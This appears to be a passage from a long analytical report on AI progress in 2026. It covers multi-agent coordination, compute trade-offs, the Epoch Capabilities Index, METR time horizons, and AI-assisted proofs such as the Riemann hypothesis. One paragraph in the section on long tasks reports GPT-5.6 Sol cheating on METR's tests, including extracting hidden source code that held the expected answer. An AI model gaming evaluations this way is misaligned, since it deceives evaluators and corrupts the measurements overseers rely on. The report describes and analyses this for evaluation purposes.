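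A more recent experiment suggests that coordination can improve a search. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), as summarised in 冷眸's *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), describes a software security test in which 45 agents with a shared forum looked for flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working independently, and used about four times as many tokens. But about half of the 266 were outside the core directories that the independent agents had to search. Within those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Coordination seems to have helped mainly by letting the agents decide where else to look.

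Anthropic observes that agents cooperate well when they use each other as tools, with a clear request and result, but have trouble working together as long-lived peers. Lemmas in a formal proof are among the clearest requests. Cooperation is harder when agents have different users. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) simulated four everyday situations, such as sharing a computing budget or placing a group food order. In all four, the group got worse results when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone, and some teams stalled as they grew.

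### How far teams could grow

Phil Trammell argued for Epoch AI in July 2026 that the need to divide research, coordinate it and recombine the results may cap what millions of virtual researchers can achieve. The effect can be large even when nearly all of the work divides. Suppose 1% of a project has to happen in a fixed order, for example because one agent must choose the approach before others can start. If N copies share the other 99% perfectly:

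speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 ÷ N)

A thousand copies finish about 91 times as fast as one, but a million finish only 100 times as fast. Coordination lowers these figures further. The lead agent in the 28.7-hour Fermat run had less than two minutes for each helper over the whole run. A team of a million would therefore need several layers of leads, and each layer could cause delays and misunderstandings.

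Faster copies would raise the cap, because they would finish the 1% of the work that must be done in order sooner. At ten times the speed, the same project could finish up to 1,000 times as fast. The cap also applies to each project separately, so a million copies could work on a thousand problems in groups of a thousand, if there were that many worth solving. And the share of work that can't be divided can shrink as models improve. In August the Fermat agents needed a specialised platform and some human direction. By November a newer model could organise a much larger team through an ordinary database, though with a head start on the mathematics.

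AI research has an additional constraint, because the copies and the experiments they design need the same chips. This is why Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* has the leading company spend only 6% of its computing power on running copies. A simple model shows what is at stake. Let A be the share of chips that run copies, B the share that run experiments, and w the importance of the copies' work:

research progress ∝ A^w × B^(1 − w)

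If copies and experiments matter equally (w = 0.5), a company that raises the copies' share of its chips from 10% to 50% has five times as many copies but makes progress only 1.7 times as fast. Raising the share to 90% gives it nine times as many copies as at the start, but progress is no faster than it was then, because the experiments have too few chips.

In this model, the best share of chips to give to copies equals w. If Dean's 6% were the best split, w would be 0.06, and doubling the number of copies without taking chips from experiments would speed up research by only about 4%. The true value of w is unknown, but it could be much higher if good researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, or lower if many ideas can be judged only in large training runs.

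Formal proof mostly avoids this competition because Lean runs on ordinary processors, which cost much less than AI chips. But those can run short too. Martin reports that when Anthropic put about 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

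## How much better each generation of models is

Running more copies of a model, or faster ones, is of little use on work the model can't do well. Model quality is hard to track over time because each test is informative only for a while. At first nearly every model fails it, and within a year or two the best models get almost everything right. A model that scores 40% on a 2026 test may be far better than one that scores 90% on a 2024 test.

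### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale by combining their scores on many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the approach, which resembles a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. Examiners use the results of students who took both exams to work out how much harder one is than the other, and can then compare students who took only one.

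Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The slope describes how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The expected score is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The software estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to best fit the whole table of scores. It doesn't use release dates or training compute. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

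What a ten-point gap means depends on the benchmark. The table compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the original ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A ten-point gain multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. Near the top of a benchmark, the same gain raises the score very little, so a model that already scores 98% on WeirdML would rise only to about 99%.

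A single number also hides differences between fields. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave it an overall score of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1's 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Developers can also train their models for well-known benchmarks, which would make the index overstate what those models can do elsewhere.

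Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so they change as new results come in. By November, Astra's overall score had risen from 166 to 169. Epoch AI had also changed its statistical method by then, but Stewart reports that this moved stronger models' scores by only about one point on average. A gap of two or three points between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### The trend since 2023

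In its first analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. This only roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, since OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first, five months later. In a later report, Epoch AI compared four measures of ability and found that progress on the ECI and some of the others sped up when reasoning models arrived.

Epoch AI now fits separate lines to the two kinds of model. The best score among models without reasoning rose about 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Since September 2024 the best score among reasoning models has risen about 14 points a year. These are some of the models that set records:

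| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous record of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. The trend line gives 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the top of the expected range and about five months ahead of the trend. One such result is not enough to conclude that the trend has changed.

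METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

Epoch AI's scores are roughly consistent with this. Anthropic's best score rose about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 24 points a year up to Fable 5.2. Some of the later gain was catching up, since Sonnet 4.5 was behind GPT-5. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the evidence had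 several plausible interpretations.

### Why points and multiples don't compare

A gain of 14 ECI points a year can't be compared directly with the 4.6-fold yearly growth in agent capacity reported by Epoch AI to show that number is growing much faster than quality. Multiples are meaningful for a count of copies, which has a true zero, but not for ECI scores, whose zero point is arbitrary. A rise from 160 to 174 is 9%, but if Epoch AI had added 1,000 to every score, the same rise would be 1.2%, with no change in the models or their test results. For the same reason, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

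Differences in ECI can be compared, so 14 points a year is more than twice as fast as 6. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear in this sense, but adds that other things people care about need not rise linearly with it.

Converting the points into another unit gives a multiple, but its size depends on the unit. A 14-point gain multiplies the odds of success by 3 on WeirdML, which is below 4.6, and by 19 on ARC-AGI, which is far above it. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of software task a model could finish. At that rate, 14 points a year is about a sevenfold annual increase in task length.

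### How long a task a model can finish

Task length is the basis of METR's time horizon, which Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time. If t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon:

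chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

At t = h, the chance of success is 50%. The number β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, for example, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the model runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when agents succeed at a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them among themselves. METR wants tasks like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes the next problem.

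A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks, even when they are all about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have grown very quickly:

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
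| o3 | about 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | about 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about one working week |

In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole period it had measured and 131 days since 2023. The faster rate is almost sevenfold growth a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the doubling time after METR's November update at about 3.6 months, which would be tenfold growth a year. The January rate matches the conversion from ECI points almost exactly, but this only modestly supports either measure because Epoch AI based the conversion on METR's results.

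### Trouble with long tasks

The horizon is least reliable for the best models. METR needs plenty of tasks that a model fails to locate the task length at which it fails half the time, and by early 2026 few such tasks were left. In May METR warned that its results above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The human times for the longest tasks were also more often guessed than measured.

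With so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, its horizon estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for earlier models changed less.

Cheating can have a much larger effect. GPT-5.6 Sol often broke the rules of METR's tests, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) gets a horizon of 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. R&D World reports that excluding the attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

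Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time could therefore hide a real change in the pace of improvement.

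METR's November update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, to try to raise the ceiling on what its tasks can measure. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that such abilities are becoming harder to measure. Astra's figure of one working week is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

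### A fast rise on one test

Scores on a single new test can rise much faster than the index. ARC-AGI-3 gives a model small interactive puzzles without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and leading models scored under 1%. In November the foundation verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. OpenAI had already reported 99.9% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

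The same model's scores differed by almost 30 points between the two setups because of how it was connected to the test. A single low score can therefore mean that a model lacks an ability, or only that its software doesn't let it use the ability.

Even the lower score is a bigger improvement than general progress would suggest. Going from 1% to 70.3% multiplies the odds of success by more than 230. On the original ARC-AGI, an increase that large would require a gain of about 26 ECI points, or nearly two years of progress at the recent rate. The record ECI score rose by only about 15 points between March and November. Either scores on ARC-AGI-3 rise much more steeply with ECI than scores on the original did, or models improved unusually fast at these puzzles, perhaps because developers trained for them.

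### Longer reasoning and more attempts

Test-time compute can turn speed and number into quality by allowing longer reasoning or more attempts. In ten minutes, a copy that writes 103 tokens per second produces about 62,000 tokens of reasoning, and one in a fast mode produces about 155,000. A thousand copies can try a thousand approaches in the same time.

Longer reasoning helps because a model can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it picks a token. When it writes down an intermediate result, later tokens can build on it, and the model can notice a mistake and go back. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without written reasoning and put its 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. METR's figure with reasoning is about a week, which is 60 to 160 times as long, though this ratio is very rough because the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

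The returns shrink as the reasoning gets longer. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on 100 puzzles from the original ARC-AGI, with two different budgets:

| Attempts per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 330,000 | 75.7% |
| 1,024 | 57 million | 87.5% |

Using about 170 times as many tokens raised the score by 12 percentage points. By the ECI formula, that equals about 4 ECI points, or half a point for each doubling of tokens. New models add about 4 ECI points in little more than three months.

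Epoch AI's scores for related models show a similar pattern:

| Base model | Version with more reasoning | Gain in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 Pro | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 3.0 |

In the first two rows, a model that reasons at length scores about 6 points higher than one that answers more or less directly. Some of that gain comes from the extra training needed to teach a model to reason well. OpenAI's standard models already reason, and the Pro versions use more computation on each question, which adds 3 points at most. This gain has grown with each version in the table, which might mean newer models make better use of extra computation. But the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

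These figures can be used to estimate roughly how much recent progress comes from reasoning for longer. In September 2024, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models began about 5 points above its line for other models, close to the 6-point gain in the table. The record score then rose another 37 points by November 2026. At the older pace of about 6 points a year, it would have risen only 13 or 14. Neither the older trend nor the initial switch to reasoning explains the remaining 23 points or so.

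Better training probably accounts for most of those 23 points. Astra used far fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks, whereas each generation would need many more than the last if models had improved only by writing more. Models have also improved at answering without written reasoning. The researchers who tested Astra this way had forecast a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade, but Astra may already have reached 30 minutes. Fable 5.2 is a partial exception because it uses unusually many tokens at its highest setting, and some of its lead may come from that extra computation.

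The o3 result also gives a crude way to convert number into quality. A 4.6-fold yearly increase in capacity is 2.2 doublings. If all of it went into more attempts at the same questions, and each doubling added half a point, the gain would be about 1 ECI point a year, compared with 14 from better models. The gain could be much larger on work that software can check, such as formal proof.

### No top experts on the scale

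None of these measures shows whether a model is better than the best people. The ECI compares models only with one another, so a score of 174 has no human equivalent. Most benchmarks also consist of questions whose answers somebody already knows. A perfect score shows that a model can match the people who wrote the test, but cannot show whether it can surpass them.

The time horizon compares models with skilled people, but not with the best ones. METR's testers are professionals with about five years of experience on average, and they start each task without the background knowledge that someone in the job would have. A one-week horizon means that a model has an even chance of finishing a task that would take such a person a week, but a leading expert might need only a day. A task can also take a week because it has many ordinary steps, even if it requires no idea that few people could have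 had. On ARC-AGI-3, people can solve every puzzle, so even a score of 100% would not show that a model is better than people.

High scores do not guarantee even ordinary professional standards on less tidy work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

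## Whether the best models surpass top human experts in open-ended work

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved theorems that leading mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while the best models failed Hong's test of ordinary work at Epoch AI. These results don't establish whether models now think better than the best people. A system could prove the theorems without being a better thinker, and its failures at ordinary work may have little to do with depth of thought.

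### What would count as superior quality

An AI system's work would be evidence of superior quality if leading experts could not have produced it even with ample time and help, such as a century and a thousand colleagues. Solving a problem first is not enough, because the system may have succeeded by working faster than people or by running as thousands of copies. A long record of human failure does not put a problem beyond human ability either. Mathematicians failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years before Wiles succeeded.

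The history of a result can help us judge whether experts would have found it with more time, which nobody can test directly. If they already had the main idea and stopped too early, more time would probably have been enough. If someone can shorten the proof soon after seeing it, the result was probably within reach too, but this is weaker evidence because following an idea is much easier than having it. It would suggest the result was out of reach if experts had considered the idea and dismissed it, or if specialists still could not follow the proof after years of study.

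How a developer chose the problem also matters. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results on 6 October, almost all of them from a simple prompt. A company that tries many open problems and publishes its successes will tend to find the ones that suit its model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that this objection does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis because for decades people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as the one whose solution would signal dangerously advanced AI.

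### The Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function equals zero only at points whose real part is ½, which form the "critical line". These zeros determine how far the number of primes strays from a smooth estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the conjecture is true, the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

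On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. It also covers the generalized hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a wider family of functions. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof of the original hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers accepted it, including two that have been formally proven never to accept a false proof.

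According to Quanta Magazine, Alpöge's expertise played a major part in repeated attempts with Claude to get closer to the result. The proof derives from Stepanov's proof of a similar hypothesis, which limits how many solutions an equation can have over a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it has a tenfold zero at each solution, there are at most 100 solutions.

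Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. Mathematicians detect a repeated zero by differentiating, and it is unclear what it would mean to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge had seen how two ideas might combine in a simplified setting and steered the search towards a similar situation in the real problem. This led to theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain corresponds to one more repetition. Claude suggested using a chain of √X lifts for primes up to X, which means a million lifts for primes up to a trillion. Alpöge said this suggestion would astonish other mathematicians and that there were dozens like it. He also said he had little mastery of the area of mathematics needed for the last stage, so by then he was following Claude's lead.

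Alpöge describes new ideas more than a tireless search. Lean and Mathlib communities also refer to "new ideas" in the proof, which mathematicians have yet to explain. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, by contrast, told colleagues that the argument contains basically all the number theory of the last 50 years. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Kai Williams (2026) recalls the mathematician Terence Tao saying in March that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether it contains either in a form others can use.

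An earlier result on the same problem looks much more like search. In August an internal research version of Claude tried to prove the full hypothesis and failed, but showed that more than 67.25% of the zeros lie on the critical line. Anthropic calls this an unintended byproduct of the original request. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and gave the checking to 60 agents, while the people overseeing it offered little beyond encouragement. But not all of the work was mechanical. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* is the transcript of one agent that spent three and a half hours on an idea assigned to it by the Claude in charge. The agent found that the idea didn't work, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not suggested, which produced a key step.

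About three weeks later, a speaker at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics presented a shorter and conceptually simpler proof of the August result, so by the test above, that result was probably within human reach. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from the August methods to the full hypothesis. He may well have been right about those methods, since the November proof took a different route. But that proof came within four months of his remark, which would therefore have been wrong as a forecast about AI.

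The November proof is the best candidate so far for work of superhuman quality. An expert who had prepared for this problem since his student days found that Claude had surpassed him on it, and many of the best number theorists had failed to solve it over 167 years. The proof's length is not evidence of superhuman quality, because a large enough team could match it. If a person could write 100 lines of checked Lean a day, 17 million lines would take one person 680 working years, but a thousand people only about eight months.

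The case for superior quality is weaker because an expert chose the direction. The proof therefore shows what Claude and a strong mathematician can do together, and Claude had failed in August when it worked with almost no guidance. Alpöge also expects others to simplify the argument massively, perhaps very soon. If a 50-page proof appears within a year and rests on one idea that specialists recognise from their own work, they were probably closer to a proof than they thought. The case for superior quality will be much stronger if they still rely on software to verify the argument in ten years.

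Comparison with unaided human work doesn't help much. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a draft of over 900 pages by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked on the same hypothesis without AI. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), readers using several AI models reported problems in the draft within hours, and Masullo says it is far from ready.

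The result surprised forecasters. Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent prediction records, put the chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026 at 10%. Their surprise shows that AI improved faster than they expected. It is little evidence about whether people could have found the proof, since a person may be able to solve a problem even when it is very hard to predict when that will happen.

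Some critics deny that Claude and Alpöge have produced a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something that people can share and understand, and that gives them insight. Seventeen million lines that nobody has understood do not meet that definition. The theorem is true either way, so the objection is about the purpose of mathematics. Still, the best human mathematicians make their results intelligible to others, which Claude has not done here. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, is more favourable and suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", after a move that AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and that experts at first took for a mistake. But anyone who knew Go could study that move the same day, whereas number theorists may need years to work out which steps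 of this proof deserve the comparison.

### Faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths

The people involved in another breakthrough have given a much clearer account of how close experts already were. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, so a list ten times as long takes a hundred times as many. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, and the classic methods take about n³ steps. Decades of work had produced only slight improvements. Researchers came to assume that nobody could lower the exponents 2 and 3, and used this assumption to argue that many other problems were also hard.

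*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes the assumptions that 3SUM requires essentially quadratic time and APSP essentially cubic time, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. The practical gain is negligible. For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is about 1% smaller than n², and the gap reaches a factor of two only when the list has 2^1250 numbers. The result matters because both assumptions were foundations of the field, and because known links between problems turn one new algorithm into faster ones for many others.

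Earlier researchers had shown that both problems reduce to a simpler one about shared connections. Suppose there are N students, N tutors and D languages, and someone has a list of student–tutor pairs and wants to know how many languages each pair has in common. If D is 10,000, checking one pair takes about 10,000 steps. If the list contains one in every 100 possible pairs, checking them one at a time takes:

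(N² ÷ 100) × 10,000 = 100 N² steps

Fast matrix multiplication can find the answers for all pairs at once in slightly more than N² steps, but 99% of those answers are useless. The new algorithm takes roughly 0.56 N² steps, ignoring constant factors, which is fewer than it would take to write down an answer for every pair. The guarantee holds only when N is at least D^18, which in this example is 10^72.

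The algorithm starts from a matrix multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and built from an identity found by Arnold Schönhage. The algorithm leaves out every operation that contributes only to unwanted answers. This can remove many operations because Schönhage's identity is sparse, but it would not work well with most fast multiplication methods.

An internal Anthropic model discovered the algorithm and later checked the main results in Lean. Alman and Vassilevska Williams removed unnecessary algebra and replaced a randomized method with a deterministic one. They also identified the earlier work the algorithm depended on, extended it to questions that arrive one at a time, and made the argument readable. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month.

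Vassilevska Williams and a doctoral student, Shyan Akmal, had already tried the central idea of cutting out unwanted operations, but with a different set of identities and without success. Vassilevska Williams came up with the plan after 2019 as a way to refute three related conjectures. Akmal tried it on a few more identities and wrote up the attempts, and the notes had gone unused since March 2023. Neither had tried Schönhage's identity, although it was in a well-known paper.

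After seeing Claude's proof, Vassilevska Williams tested how much those notes helped. Two publicly available models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, received the notes, Coppersmith's paper and a paper stating the three conjectures, with instructions not to search the internet. Fable 5.1 refuted the conjectures in about 20 minutes and Opus 5.5 in 27. A second prompt led each to a fast algorithm for the shared-connections problem in another 30 to 45 minutes, and the remaining steps followed from known reductions. Without the notes, both models failed in all three of their attempts. In one attempt, Fable 5.1 wrote that it did not think a refutation existed along that route.

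On this evidence, the result does not meet the test for superior quality. The experts had the right approach and only needed to apply it to one more identity, so they would very likely have succeeded with more time. Vassilevska Williams thinks other researchers were about as close. The experiment is small, with one run per model when the notes were supplied, but the difference between the two conditions is large.

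The internal model still did something impressive. The notes were unpublished, so it probably came up with the approach independently, as two leading experts had, and it then finished the work, which they had not. That puts its ideas on a level with theirs, but it was more persistent, which is easy for a system that doesn't get discouraged or have other work to do.

### Other famous problems

Several other autumn results also built on human ideas. In September OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium Prize problems, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed forcing, the approach it used. In October OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined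 in four dimensions. The five outside experts who accepted the proof in November also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it rests on. The other half of the Yang–Mills Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the smallest mass the theory allows, was still open in late November.

In both cases the model finished a programme that people had begun. If the main idea was already in print, the most natural explanation is that the physicists and mathematicians lacked the time or stamina to finish, although finishing can be the harder part and they had had years to do it.

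The picture is less clear for two optimization results that OpenAI released on 24 November. They address what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in the field. The first is a new algorithm for linear programming, which means finding the best choice under a set of limits, such as a factory's most profitable mix of products given its materials and machines. The algorithm is strongly polynomial, meaning the number of arithmetic steps grows moderately with the number of products and limits and does not depend on how many digits the figures have. The second result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The possible choices in a linear program form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and the conjecture held that a short path of edges always joins any two of its corners.

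The linear programming result is somewhat better evidence of insight than the disproof of the conjecture, because search alone could more easily have produced the disproof. Disproving the conjecture requires showing that solids without short paths exist, so one lucky construction is enough. An algorithm has to work for every possible input, so its discoverer needs a reason why it never fails. However, a model can also arrive at a general argument by trying many and discarding those with gaps.

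The strongest contrast with 3SUM is a result about 3-SAT, which asks whether any choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. Trying every choice takes 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the number of steps must always grow by some fixed factor for each added variable. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which Anthropic contributed to the website Hexagon, refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm found by an internal Claude model and checked in Lean. The site labels the paper as primarily AI-generated text, with human understanding of "some parts". A result that its publisher only partly understands is more likely to be beyond what experts would have found than one they could rewrite within weeks. But the label dates from the day of publication, and a long machine-written argument may be hard to follow because of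 the writing rather than the mathematics.

### Ordinary professional work

Outside mathematics, the best models still often fall short of competent professionals, let alone the best ones. Three tests from late 2026 show this in different ways:

| Test | What the model does | Standard it has to meet | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Completes a real freelance project | At least as good as the paid professional's version | 41.3% |
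| FrontierCode 2.0 | Writes a change to a software project | The project's maintainer would accept the change | 49.1% |
| Epoch AI's test | Does tasks from Epoch AI's own work | What Epoch AI expects of an employee | None of six models met it |

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. Each project includes the client's brief, the files the freelancer started from, and the work the client paid for. People compare the AI's version with the professional's. At launch, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

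The success rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, multiplying the odds of success by about 27, so the remaining gap may close soon. But even a score of 100% would show only that a model is as good as the freelancer a client happened to hire. The freelancer's version is still better on nearly 60% of the projects, so a system with this record is not a quality superintelligence, whatever theorems it can prove.

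The coding company Cognition launched the FrontierCode 2.0 test in October. Many older coding tests pass any code that satisfies a set of automatic checks. But a project's long-term maintainer may reject working code because it is hard to read, duplicates something the project already has or will cause trouble later. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

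Some failures on these tests come from a lack of experience rather than weaker thinking. A maintainer's standards depend partly on the project's habits and history, and Epoch AI's staff know what their colleagues want. A brilliant newcomer would also fail some of these tasks in the first week, and each copy of a model is always a newcomer because copies don't keep what they learn. The results therefore reflect both how well a model thinks and how little experience it has. That combination is the right measure for an employer deciding whether to use the model, but it understates how well the model thinks.

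Models still make mistakes on questions that anyone could answer, and inexperience can't explain those. In November Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

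Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the upper limit of a model's ability and hide its failures on easy questions. Such failures matter more in long jobs. If a job has 20 steps as easy as these questions, and the model gets each right 97% of the time, it will finish without a mistake only 54% of the time, unless it catches its own errors. Trouble with images may also account for some of the failures on the Remote Labor Index, where much of the work is visual. The exam exaggerates the problem for everyday use, since its questions were chosen because a model got them wrong. Still, no leading mathematician fails as often on questions that everybody else finds easy.

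### Whether checkable answers explain the pattern

The usual explanation for this uneven record is that models excel where software can check their answers. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Kai Williams says this kind of intelligence might not extend much beyond mathematics and coding, so models could solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

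During reinforcement learning, automatic checking makes it practical to score millions of attempts, which improves the model itself. When the model is in use, checking only filters out failed attempts, so the gain comes from the number of attempts rather than their quality. Fable 5.1 needed only one run to refute the three conjectures once it had the right approach, which suggests that training has made a real difference. The August result, which involved 650 failed ideas, depended more on filtering.

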